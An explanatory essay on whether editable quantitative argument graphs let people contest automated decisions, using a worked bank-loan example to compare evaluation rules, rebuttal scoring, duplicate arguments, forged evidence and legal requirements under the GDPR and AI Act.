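| A way to trace the result | Show the graph and recompute | Full | Nothing more |
| A way to try out a correction | Change a base score or edge weight and recompute | Full | Nothing more |
| A hearing | Add an argument | Partial | Read it and judge its strength |
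| Correction of wrong data | Attack a premise or change a base score | Partial | Correct the file behind the graph |
| Exclusion of an improper reason | Remove an attack | Partial | Check whether other scores reflect the same reason |
| A possible change of outcome | Recompute | Partial | Adopt the new verdict |
| An effect on later cases | Edit the shared graph | Partial | Approve and test the edit |
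| A say in the design | Edit the shared graph before launch | Partial | Invite people and act on their views |
| A challenge to the decision standard | Edit the shared graph | Partial | Reconsider the threshold and the evaluation rule |
| Notice that a program decides | None | Absent | Tell people |
| Review by a person with authority | None | Absent | Appoint one |
| Independence from the operator | None | Absent | Accept an outside reviewer |
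| A time limit | None | Absent | Set one and keep to it |
| Help or representation | None | Absent | Pay for it or allow it |
| A challenge to automation itself | None | Absent | Reconsider the use of a program |

Every full match concerns information or arithmetic. A requirement that somebody judge, agree or act has a partial match at best. Even the full matches depend on the assumptions, since a borrower would learn little from a graph with hundreds of links.

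In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) make the much larger claim that argumentation is ideal for systems that have to comply with the GDPR and the AI Act, because people can both understand and contest its explanations. They add that people cannot challenge explanations based on examples or rules. But a regulator could object to a bank's lending rule without any argument graph, and Article 86 of the AI Act contains no right to contest a decision. They support their claim mainly with four illustrative disputes under Italian law, which they turned into graphs themselves, and they list testing in real courts as future work. Kampik and colleagues write more cautiously that argumentation "may have the potential" to be a key enabler of contestable AI, which fits the table better.

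### When a decision counts as wrong

Suppose the bank does read the applicant's argument. It then needs a standard for deciding whether she is right, which the law does not supply. Freiesleben and colleagues derive one from the operator's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and it accepts some risk of misjudging them. This gives three decisions about the same person:

- The normatively correct decision is to lend if she would in fact repay.
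- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with her features x repays, and τ is the threshold the bank has chosen.
- The actual decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability, and x̃ is the information the bank holds about her.

The actual decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one.

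Suppose the bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 90%. If 88% of people with the applicant's features repay, and the model estimates this correctly, the refusal is epistemically correct. It is still normatively contestable if she is one of the 88% who would have repaid. If the true figure is 93% but the model estimates 88%, the refusal is epistemically contestable whether or not she would have repaid.

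A decision is "normatively correct" here if it fits the principle the operator has adopted, whether or not it is morally right. A bank with an objectionable principle can therefore make normatively correct decisions.

The loan graph has no equivalent of p(x). Its score of 0.40 reflects the balance of reasons for and against lending, and DF-QuAD does not convert this into a 40% chance of repayment. The rebuttal raises the score to 0.68 and changes the graph's result, but whether the refusal was epistemically contestable depends on how well the scores predict repayment.

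### Errors somewhere nearby

Someone who asks why a model's decision went against her usually gets one of the standard kinds of explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues examine what she can prove by combining these explanations with a sound rule of thumb.

A counterfactual explanation might show that the model would have approved someone almost identical to her. If two people so alike should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the other person's approval rather than her rejection.

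Another method, LIME, estimates whether each feature raises or lowers the result by fitting a simple linear model to the program's outputs for similar cases. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the applicant's chance of approval, which seems absurd. If the linear model fits well enough, the program's probability estimate must be wrong for this applicant or a similar one, though perhaps by too little to change any decision.

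A third method, Anchors, looks for facts that together almost always produce the same decision in similar cases. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that it, too, can reveal only that the model decides wrongly about someone similar. They call a decision of this kind "somewhere contestable". Most models make errors somewhere, so an error about someone similar gives a bank little reason to reverse a particular refusal. The rules of thumb also have exceptions. A lender can rightly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old who is otherwise the same, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan.

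An argument graph that makes the decision avoids part of this problem, because the applicant sees the reasons the bank used in her own case and does not have to infer them from how the model treats similar people. She still needs evidence from outside the graph to tell whether those reasons are right about her.

### Placing the evidence in the graph

Freiesleben and colleagues hold that wrong information, neglected evidence and disagreement between equally good models can each be enough to reverse a decision.

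They prove that a decision based on wrong information is epistemically contestable if the model itself is sound and would have decided differently with the correct facts. In a graph, the applicant can attack the premise that contains the mistake. Suppose the bank mixed up two files and she never took a career break. She adds "the break belongs to another customer", with a base score of 0.9, as an attack on "employment was not continuous". The strength of that objection falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and the strength of "grant the loan" rises to 0.76.

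Removing the objection would have given 0.80, so the false fact still counts slightly against her, which can decide a close case. If the graph also contained an objection about her debts with a strength of 0.58, removing the false fact would give 0.51 and a loan, whereas attacking it would give 0.493 and a refusal. The attack is a good way to record the dispute, but once the bank agrees that the fact is false, it should delete the objection or rebuild the graph from the corrected file.

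If the mistake made a reason in her favour look too weak, the bank has to raise that reason's score, and an attack is the wrong operation. A misread payslip, for example, lowers the score of "income covers the repayments".

The simplest check for wrong information doesn't require an argument graph. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She might discover the error by testing one counterfactual after another, but Huang and Grote point out that the bank could just ask her to confirm its records.

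Neglected evidence corresponds most directly to a change in an argument graph, because it becomes a new argument. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts and the document's version history. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available, and prove a version of it for decisions. They show that an ideal predictor with additional evidence makes, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions than one without it.

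A bank has no ideal predictor for an employer's letter, and may have no data at all on borrowers whose employers required a career break. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the person then has to explain why the evidence changes her chances, and that the two sides will often have to negotiate. But the graph needs a numerical score for the rebuttal. The 0.7 would have to come from the negotiation or from somebody's judgment, and the proof does not guarantee that it is right.

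Disagreement between models is different because it concerns the system. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a bank could produce many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose it trains ten and seven of them refuse the applicant. If refusing her is correct, three models are wrong, and if lending is correct, seven are. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this lower bound in general, and want operators to tell people how much the models disagree about their cases.

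The bound applies to how the bank chose its model and does not establish whether that model is one of those that gave the wrong result for her. It is therefore weaker evidence against a particular refusal than a corrected fact, but it is still a good reason for someone to review the case.

Adding the disagreement to the loan graph would not help the applicant much. She could enter "three of ten equally good models approved me" as a supporter with a strength of 0.3, which would raise her score to 0.46. Even with a strength of 0.5, the highest value the bound can have, her score would reach exactly 0.50 and the bank would still refuse. More seriously, the same disagreement would also cast doubt on an approval, but a supporter can count only in favour of one. A similar problem arises for banks that use argument graphs, because several sets of base scores may be equally defensible. A bank could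 compute the verdict under each set and report how many lead to approval, but that report would be a comparison of graphs, not an argument in any of them.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this. They say the right to express a point of view covers submitting new evidence, and the right to an explanation could cover testing alternative inputs and learning about disagreement between models. The claim about new evidence follows naturally from the text. The CJEU's ruling in CK's case gives some support to the claim about alternative inputs. The claim about disagreement is the most ambitious, and relies partly on a passage in the regulation's preamble about using appropriate statistical procedures.

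### How much the word should cover

How well a graph meets the contestability requirement also depends on how contestability is defined. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, requiring only information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that the operator revoke the decision. They use "revoke" as shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun. For simplicity, they assume the decision is fully automated, but they allow experts to help the person interpret the information.

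Alfrink and colleagues' framework defines contestability much more broadly, as protecting people by ensuring that a human can intervene "as part of a procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers". It should also guard against illegitimate and unjust decision-making. Moreira and colleagues likewise include the power to influence how a system makes future decisions.

An argument graph exceeds the requirements of the narrow definition but doesn't meet all of the broad one's. If the loan graph shows the applicant a reason she can refute, she has the information Huang and Grote ask for, and they don't require that she also be able to add arguments and recompute. On the broad definition, editing the graph is not enough unless a person at the bank is also involved.

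Huang and Grote prefer the narrow version because the information needed to justify using a model on a whole population may differ from what one person needs to challenge one decision. This distinction is useful for researchers who design explanations, but it would be a poor guide to compliance because Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists human intervention alongside the right to contest. The two sides also disagree less than their definitions suggest, since Huang and Grote accept that a person's ability to contest a decision depends on legal and institutional support as well as information.

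Most helpfully for this section, they distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition uses the triggering standard.

A graph suits the triggering standard. The bank could provisionally give any documented argument a strength of 1 and see whether the verdict changes. In the version of the loan graph with an added objection about existing debts, scoring the training rebuttal at 0.7 left the applicant at 0.49. Full strength would raise her to 0.55, so the outcome depends on how much the bank trusts her letter, and somebody should read it carefully. The same calculation cannot satisfy the overturn standard, because it assumes that the argument deserves full strength, which the review has to establish.

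Under the GDPR, the bank could not refuse human intervention to applicants who fail this test, because Article 22(3) does not make that right depend on the strength of their evidence. But the bank could use the test to decide which cases to review first.

### What no edit supplies

A reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision and some independence from the people who made it. An employee who chose the score of 0.8 for career breaks, for example, is badly placed to judge whether it should be 0.5. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look", meaning an impartial reconsideration on a defined timetable, with an explanation and a remedy.

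In the loan graph, the bank writes the objections, sets the scores, chooses the evaluation rule and judges the replies. It can also keep adding counterarguments indefinitely. Someone independent has to be able to end the exchange and decide who has won. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict, as they often do when an error would cost the bank money or embarrass it.

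Time limits are a similar case. A computer can recalculate the loan graph in a fraction of a second, but the bank might take three months to score the employer's letter. The GDPR's one-month limit for telling someone what has happened to her request does more to prevent that delay than a faster program would.

Many people will also need help challenging decisions. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as high-risk for chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron often causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so this reasoning does not apply to him. He could make this point by adding one attack to an argument graph, but only if he knew how his diet, his condition and the prediction were connected. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a case worker who can ask the right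 questions, much as a doctor does with a patient who doesn't know what might be causing a headache. They concede that this would be expensive.

Moreira and colleagues include a similar condition in their formal definition, which requires that people be able to act on an explanation given their own capabilities. A graph that only a statistician could edit would not meet this condition. Leofante and colleagues note earlier proposals for class actions. These would require a way to show that many graphs contain the same mistake, which an applicant cannot do if she sees only her own graph.

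A person may object to the standard itself. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out such challenges, such as the argument that schools should not penalise students for using generative AI in exams. If the bank's threshold were 0.35 instead of 0.5, the applicant would have got her loan without any rebuttal. But the threshold is not an argument, so she cannot attack it. The threshold also places the burden of proof on her, because the bank refuses at exactly 0.50.

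Some graphs include part of the standard for judging arguments. In a value-based argumentation framework, every argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if its target promotes a higher-ranked value than the attacker does. Prajescu and Confalonieri apply this to a customer who asks his bank to refund a payment he says he never authorised. They suppose that the court ranks customer protection first, followed by compliance with the law, fairness, security and due diligence. Under this ranking, the customer wins. If customer protection moved to the bottom and the other values stayed in order, the bank would win, even though every argument and attack stayed the same. The ranking is explicit, so someone can dispute it. However, the framework does not determine who may change the ranking, and a bank is unlikely to let borrowers it has refused rank its values.

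An objection to automation fits worst, because it concerns the procedure and the graph can represent only reasons for and against the loan. Suppose the applicant believes that no program should decide whether she gets a loan, and adds this as an attack with a strength of 0.7 on "grant the loan". Her score falls from 0.40 to 0.33. If she enters it as a support instead, the use of a program counts as a reason to lend to her.

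### A graph that supports a human hearing

Supporters of argument graphs can answer most of these points by giving up the idea that the graph determines the outcome. A person would hear the challenge and use the graph to follow the arguments and record her reasons. Vasileiou and colleagues say they aim to amplify the people involved, not replace them.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea furthest. Evaluative AI presents several possible answers with the evidence for and against each, and leaves the choice to a person. Its supporters worry about programs that recommend an answer and then explain it, because studies have found that people tend to follow or dismiss such recommendations without enough thought. A bank employee who sees "refuse, 0.40" before reading the applicant's letter might do the same.

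In their medical example, an argument graph links symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31. This ranking is the system's preference, not a final decision. A doctor can dispute a piece of evidence, an argument's starting score or the ranking, and can add evidence or another treatment. At the bank, an employee might compare approval, refusal and a smaller loan in the same way.

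The record is the most convincing part of this reply, because it would help to enforce the duty to answer that Sarra describes. If an employee confirms the refusal without comment, the training rebuttal stays in the graph with nothing attacking it, and an appeal body can see that nobody answered it. An ordinary refusal letter can hide the lack of an answer behind a general phrase such as "after careful consideration". To uphold the refusal openly, the employee has to add a counterargument, lower a score or reduce a weight, each a specific step that the applicant can dispute.

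This would improve on many appeals, but the recomputed verdict would become only advice. Since the employee may ignore the score, the guarantee that a stronger rebuttal cannot hurt the applicant would apply to the score but not to the decision. Two employees may also decide differently from the same graph, so the bank loses some of the repeatability that made a fixed formula attractive. A fair appeal again depends on whether the employee has authority, time and independence, which the graph does not provide. A bank could even use an editable graph to make a weak procedure look fair. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that organisations can win deference by showcasing procedures that change little in practice.

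The reply is also untested. Yin and colleagues present a position paper with a simplified medical example and report no trial with doctors or patients. They say it is unclear whether existing evaluation rules keep a ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly.

Having a loan officer make the original decision as well as hear the challenge also has a legal drawback. If she really weighs the arguments, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant may lose the right to contest it under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. The Consumer Credit Directive fills much of that gap for borrowers, but a rejected job applicant could not rely on it. Huang and Grote add that such decisions are harder to contest in practice, because the person affected has to find out how the human used the program's output. A bank that uses a graph this way should therefore promise a review of the officer's decisions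 too, and record in the graph which arguments she accepted and why.

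## How a recomputed verdict can go wrong

The formula that recomputes the score doesn't check the arguments, links and numbers in the graph, so a mistake in any of them can lead to an unjustified verdict even when the arithmetic is correct. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* similarly notes that a decision isn't right just because it is documented well enough for an auditor to reconstruct it.

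### Who scores the rebuttal

Most of the calculations so far have given the applicant's rebuttal about required training a base score of 0.7, without anyone having to justify it. A rebuttal with score r reduces the strength of the employment objection to 0.8 × (1 − r), and under DF-QuAD the final strength of "grant the loan" is 0.4 + 0.4r. This exceeds 0.5 only if r is above 0.25. With a score of 0.2 the result is 0.48, and the bank refuses the loan even though it has admitted the rebuttal to the graph.

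Whoever chooses r can therefore decide the case. These scores are invented, but each is one that the scorer might plausibly give.

| Who scores the rebuttal | Base score | "Grant the loan" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 1.0 | 0.80 | Grant |
| A bank employee | 0.2 | 0.48 | Refuse |
| A language model | 0.5 | 0.60 | Grant |
| A neutral reviewer | 0.7 | 0.68 | Grant |

The applicant has every reason to give her own rebuttal the highest score, so the bank learns nothing from that score. The bank's employee has an incentive to score the rebuttal low, and can easily reject it without answering it by adding it to the graph with a score of, say, 0.2.

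A language model has no stake in the loan, but its scores may not measure what matters. In the ArgLLM experiments, the scoring prompt contained the text of an argument and the statement it was for or against. A model that received only the sentence "the break was training the employer required" would have no letter to check, so an honest applicant and a liar who typed that sentence could expect the same score. The prompt also asked for a single number for both how true the argument was and how well it supported or refuted the statement. Freedman and colleagues told the model to choose moderate values when in doubt. Doing so would help this applicant, because a moderate score is well above 0.25, but it would hurt someone who needed a high score.

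A model's scores can also change between runs. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* acknowledges this about its own system. If the model scored the rebuttal 0.22 on Monday and 0.28 on Tuesday, the loan's score would rise from 0.488 to 0.512.

A neutral reviewer is the best of the four, if the bank appoints one, but neutral people also disagree. Freedman and colleagues consider argument scoring quite subjective and expect people's scores for the same argument to vary widely. This variation changes the verdict only when the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Reviewers who score the rebuttal at 0.2 and 0.3 reach opposite verdicts, while those who score it at 0.5 and 0.9 reach the same one.

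The rebuttal's threshold depends on scores the bank chose earlier. If the objection has strength a and the support has strength s, the rebuttal has to score more than 1 − s/a. With the objection at 0.8 and the support, income, at 0.6, the threshold is 0.25. If the bank had scored the objection at 1, the threshold would have been 0.4. In the version of the graph with an added objection about existing debts, it is 0.75. A neutral reviewer who scores only the rebuttal therefore leaves much of the bank's influence in place, so the reviewer should be able to review the original scores as well.

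*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests separating the writing of an argument from its scoring. In the paper's existing software, one agent does both. The paper proposes a written scoring guide whose first question is whether the cited source applies to the case. If it doesn't, the argument gets no score and stays out of the calculation. If it does, the assessor considers how direct and specific the evidence is, and records her own name, her reasons and the version of the guide. Independent assessors would then check whether other people reach similar scores and whether the scores improve decisions. For the training rebuttal, the assessor might check whether the letter names the applicant, covers the dates of the applicant's break and states that the course was compulsory.

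Even with a scoring guide, assessors will sometimes choose different scores, but the difference often won't change the verdict. To check, the bank could have two assessors score the rebuttal separately, without knowing the threshold, and compute the verdict for each score. If the verdicts differ, the bank should tell the applicant that her case depends on how much weight her letter deserves, and have someone decide that question and give reasons.

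### The same argument entered twice

Suppose the rebuttal scores 0.2 and the applicant submits it again in slightly different words. DF-QuAD combines the two copies into an attack of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The employment objection falls to 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512 and "grant the loan" rises to 0.544, so the bank lends even though the applicant has given no new reason or evidence.

A rebuttal with any score above zero will succeed if it is copied enough times. One scored at only 0.05 succeeds with six copies, which bring the loan's score to 0.506. Quadratic energy is also vulnerable, because it adds the strengths of the copies. Under that rule, the 0.2 rebuttal needs three copies to succeed.

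The bank can benefit from repetition too, perhaps without intending to. A program that reads the applicant's file might produce both "employment was not continuous" and "there is a gap in the employment record", each scored at 0.8. If she answers only the first, with a rebuttal scored at 0.7, the two objections still combine to 0.848 and the loan scores 0.376. She has to notice that they are the same objection and answer both versions, which raises the loan's score to 0.589.

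Repeated evidence can also decide the outcome of the air-conditioning example in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, where a fault code and a record of the replaced part come from one warranty claim. Counting only the fault code cuts the sensor's initial score from 0.907 to about zero, so the loose linkage is chosen as the cause before the steward has corrected anything. The choice of cause therefore depends on whether the two entries are one piece of evidence, which is debatable.

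The obvious remedy is to merge duplicates, which is easy when the wording is identical but much harder when two arguments only overlap. *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with an online debate about immortality. One participant argued that nobody has lived to 150, so we shouldn't expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another argued that everyone in history has died, so the chance of immortality keeps shrinking. The arguments are similar, but the reply that a chance close to zero is still not zero answers only the second. A program that merged them would count the reply against both.

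The same could happen to the loan applicant. She might make one argument that her employer required the course, and another that her employer required it and paid her throughout. If payroll records show that she was not paid, the second argument fails but the first is unaffected. Merging the two would let the bank defeat the first argument by rebutting only the second.

A program that merges arguments also needs a rule for scoring the result. Amgoud and colleagues suggest favouring the most credible version if scores represent the credibility of sources. If they represent votes in an online debate, an average may be more suitable. Averaging would be dangerous in a loan dispute. Suppose the applicant's rebuttal scores 0.3, which gives the loan a score of 0.52, enough for approval. If a relative then submits a vague version of the rebuttal that scores 0.1, the average is 0.2 and the bank refuses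 the loan. An opponent could do this deliberately by submitting a weak copy of a good argument.

Another approach keeps overlapping arguments separate but discounts them. In *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, Amgoud and David (2021) apply the discount before the evaluation rule combines the attackers. In their example, three attackers, each with a strength of 1, argue for lower taxes. The first cites better living standards and the second a better quality of life, which they treat as the same reason. The third cites better healthcare and social justice, which partly overlaps with the other two. The program could keep the first attacker at 1, reduce the second to 0 and count only the new part of the third, which is 0.5 if the overlap is a half. Under the rule in the example, their target then ends at 0.40, compared with 0.25 if the program ignores the similarities.

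The discount depends on a similarity score, which someone also has to choose. If a discount like this is applied before DF-QuAD in the loan graph, a second rebuttal scored at 0.2 counts as 0.2 × (1 − m), where m is its similarity to the first.

| Similarity of the two rebuttals | Second rebuttal counts as | "Grant the loan" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.20 | 0.544 | Grant |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.512 | Grant |
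| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.499 | Refuse |
| 1 (identical) | 0.00 | 0.480 | Refuse |

The verdict changes at a similarity of about 0.69. Amgoud and David assume a measure of similarity is available, and a bank would probably use software that compares the meanings of sentences. Such software could easily rate "my employer required the course" and "my employer did not object to the course" as highly similar, even though the two claims are very different.

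Even a perfect measure of meaning would not be enough, because two people can make the same claim on independent grounds. If the training provider confirms that the employer enrolled the applicant on a compulsory course, its statement may mean the same as the employer's letter, but it should still count as corroboration. The program therefore needs a record of where each argument came from. The bank could keep a single rebuttal in the graph and attach the letter and the provider's statement to it as evidence. If the rebuttal scores 0.2 on the letter alone and the provider's statement supports it with a strength of 0.5, DF-QuAD raises the rebuttal to 0.6 and the loan to 0.64. A photocopy of the letter would add nothing, provided that someone checks the sources.

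### Two rules, two verdicts

The evaluation rule can also determine how much repetition counts. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes one rule that favours the number of attackers over their quality and another that does the reverse. A rule that counted only the strongest rebuttal would make duplicates harmless, but it would ignore a second rebuttal that made a different point.

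DF-QuAD and quadratic energy gave the same verdict when the training rebuttal scored 0.7, but they give different verdicts if it scores 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the rebuttal then halves the employment objection from 0.8 to 0.4. Income, at 0.6, outweighs that by 0.2, so "grant the loan" ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Under quadratic energy, the rebuttal removes only 0.5² / (1 + 0.5²) = 20% of the objection's strength, leaving it at 0.64. The objection now outweighs income by 0.04, so the loan scores 0.499 and the bank refuses it. The rebuttal needs a score above about 0.58 to succeed under this rule, compared with 0.25 under DF-QuAD.

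Quadratic energy is sometimes more lenient than DF-QuAD. Suppose there is no rebuttal, the objection scores 0.9, and two arguments for the loan, income and savings, each score 0.5. DF-QuAD combines the supporters into 0.75, less than the objection's 0.9, and the loan scores 0.425. Quadratic energy adds them to make 1.0, and the loan scores 0.505. Neither rule always gives borrowers the higher score, so the bank can't simply choose the more lenient one.

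Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by listing principles that a good rule should satisfy. For example, an argument with a strength of zero should have no effect. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) check several rules against 12 of these principles and propose new rules. One is a modified quadratic energy rule, which reduces the effect of one side's lead when both sides have many arguments. Another, DReLU, adds or subtracts directly and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table shows the results of four rules on the loan graph with the rebuttal at 0.5, using the default settings and the sum-based versions of the two new rules.

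| Rule | Employment objection after the rebuttal | "Grant the loan" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.40 | 0.600 | Grant |
| Quadratic energy | 0.64 | 0.499 | Refuse |
| Modified quadratic energy | 0.64 | Just under 0.500 | Refuse |
| DReLU | 0.55 | 0.501 | Grant |

According to Alfano and colleagues, the last three rules satisfy all 12 principles, yet they give different results for this loan. The principles exclude some strange behaviour but allow rules to differ on how much a good answer should weaken an objection.

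Alfano and colleagues warn that existing rules can give very different and sometimes opposite results, but their example is weaker evidence of opposite results than it appears. In it, a claim about AI and jobs starts at 0.5, with one attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. They report final strengths of 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy, 0.41 under a third rule and 0.62 under a fourth, which is based on neural networks. But the formula they print for the fourth rule gives about 0.35, so all four results are below 0.5 and differ only in how weak they make the claim. The choice of rule is fairly unlikely to change the verdict in lopsided graphs like this one, but it can matter in the loan graph with the rebuttal, where the two sides are closer.

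Average accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing between the rules. When Freedman and colleagues repeated their fact-checking experiments with quadratic energy, the results closely matched those of DF-QuAD. Accuracy was identical for the simplest graphs, in which a neutral claim has one supporter and one attacker, because under both rules such a claim counts as true exactly when its supporter is the stronger of the two. But the rules can give different verdicts when people contest a decision by answering an argument or adding another to one side.

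The bank should therefore choose its rule before it sees any challenges, publish it, and record which version produced each verdict. *ArgLLM-App* offers a choice of rules, which is useful for exploring a claim, but in a loan dispute whoever controlled that choice could look for a rule that gave a favourable answer. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* recommends comparing rules on the same evidence and possible answers, using cases where independent people have already settled the right answer. A lender will have few such cases among the people it refused.

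An easier safeguard is to compute every contested verdict under two or three rules. If the verdicts agree, the applicant has less reason to worry about the choice of rule. If they disagree, as they do here, the bank should treat the case as undecided and pass it to a person.

### False and strategic arguments

A system that accepts arguments from the people it judges will receive some false ones. If an applicant forges a letter from her employer and the bank scores the resulting rebuttal at 0.7, the loan scores 0.68, the same as it would with a genuine letter. The guarantee that a stronger rebuttal can't hurt her also applies when the rebuttal rests on a forgery.

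In their position paper on evaluative AI, Yin and colleagues list misleading or poor-quality evidence among the limitations of their approach. They argue that a system must be open to be contestable, and that openness lets users submit such evidence, deliberately or by accident. They suggest two safeguards, "permissioned contribution" and "trust-aware weighting", which they describe as only partial. They don't explain how either would work, so the details here are one possible reading.

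Permissioned contribution would restrict who can add arguments, or which kinds of argument can be added. The bank might accept evidence about a career break only if the employer submits it through a secure website. That would stop most home-made letters, but it would also shut out an honest applicant whose former employer has closed down, or has fallen out with her and won't reply. Some respondents in the Australian consultation wanted to involve lawyers and community groups, who would have no way to help if only the applicant herself could add arguments.

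Trust-aware weighting would admit everyone's arguments but count some of them less. The bank could do this by putting an edge weight on the rebuttal. At a base score of 0.7, that weight again has to exceed about 0.36 for the loan to be approved.

| Who submits the rebuttal | Trust weight | "Grant the loan" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest new customer | 0.3 | 0.484 | Refuse |
| Customer of 20 years with a forged letter | 0.9 | 0.652 | Grant |

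The weight measures the bank's confidence in the person, which may have little to do with whether this letter is genuine. A person can earn trust through a record of accurate statements, much as Potyka suggests scoring experts by their past accuracy. But most borrowers contest a decision once, if ever, and have no such record. The bank would probably rely on what it already knows about them, which risks circularity. If it distrusts the applicant because of her interrupted employment, the objection she is trying to answer also reduces the weight of her answer.

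Filters can do more harm than good even when they are fairly accurate. Suppose 100 applicants submit rebuttals and 10 of these are false. A filter that blocks 80% of the false rebuttals and only 10% of the honest ones will stop eight false rebuttals and nine honest ones. The bank would notice fewer bad loans but not the nine applicants it had wrongly blocked, since their arguments never reached the graph.

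Checking the evidence is usually better than rating the person. A bank employee can call the employer, compare the dates on the letter with payroll records, or ask for the contract. This takes more work than assigning a trust weight, but it tests the evidence itself and gives the applicant a finding she can dispute. The bank can limit the work by checking only evidence that would change the verdict. A filter can still help decide which letters to check first, as long as a person looks at the ones it flags and the applicant learns that her evidence is in doubt.

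A party can argue strategically without saying anything false. An applicant might mention only the favourable part of a letter, and a bank might list every minor point against her so that she runs out of time to answer them. Checking each document won't catch either tactic. The other side has to be able to see the whole source and add what is missing, and limiting the number of separate objections would make it harder for the bank to overwhelm her.

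### When the graph doesn't make the decision

All the calculations above assume that the bank takes its verdict from the graph. Some graphs only explain a decision that another program makes. Suppose a neural network scores the applicant at 0.42 and refuses her, and the bank has built the loan graph to imitate the network. The graph gives 0.40, which looks close. When she adds her rebuttal, the graph's score rises to 0.68. The network still gives 0.42, because it has no input for the reason behind a career break and nobody has changed it. The applicant sees on her screen that her challenge succeeded, but the bank refuses her again.

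This can happen even if the graph has imitated the network well. If the graph matched the network's verdict for 95 out of 100 past applicants, that would show how closely the two agreed before anyone edited the graph, but not what the network will do after an edit.

Freedman and colleagues contrast ArgLLMs with chain-of-thought prompting, where the written steps may not be what produced the answer, so correcting a step may not change the answer. ArgLLMs avoid this problem because the program computes the verdict from the graph.

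The multi-layer perceptron, a common type of neural network, is an intermediate case. In their work on edge weights, Yin and colleagues point out that such a network is itself an argument graph with weighted links. The graph describes the network exactly, so changing a weight in the graph also changes it in the network, provided the bank then runs the edited version. However, the "arguments" are the network's internal units, which rarely correspond to a reason that a borrower could state or answer. The bank also uses the same network for everyone, so an edit made for one applicant could change the results of others.

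| Relation between graph and decision | Effect of adding the training rebuttal | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The graph produces the verdict | The verdict is recomputed | Adopt the new verdict |
| The graph is the network in another form | None until someone adds units or changes weights | Run the edited network and check other applicants |
| The graph imitates a separate model | None | Override or retrain the model |

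For a graph of the last kind, the right remedy depends on the mistake. If the bank misread a payslip, it can correct the figure and run the network again, because income is one of the network's inputs. Rerunning it won't help the applicant with the training break. The bank would have to let a person override the result or retrain the network with a new input, which could take months and require data the bank doesn't have.

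The bank could also promise that whenever someone contests a decision, the graph's verdict will replace the network's. This gives the challenge a real effect but creates a loophole. The graph and the network disagree on five applicants in 100, and the network will have refused some of these even though the unedited graph favours them. Those applicants could win by submitting any objection, however weak. The bank can close the loophole by overriding the network only when the accepted argument itself moves the graph from refusal to approval. It should still review the other disagreements, since they suggest that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

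An applicant can't tell from the screen which kind of graph she is editing. A regulator could find out by removing the main objection from the graph of each of several test applications and checking whether the bank's final decisions change. If they stay the same, the bank should not describe the graph as a way to contest its decisions.
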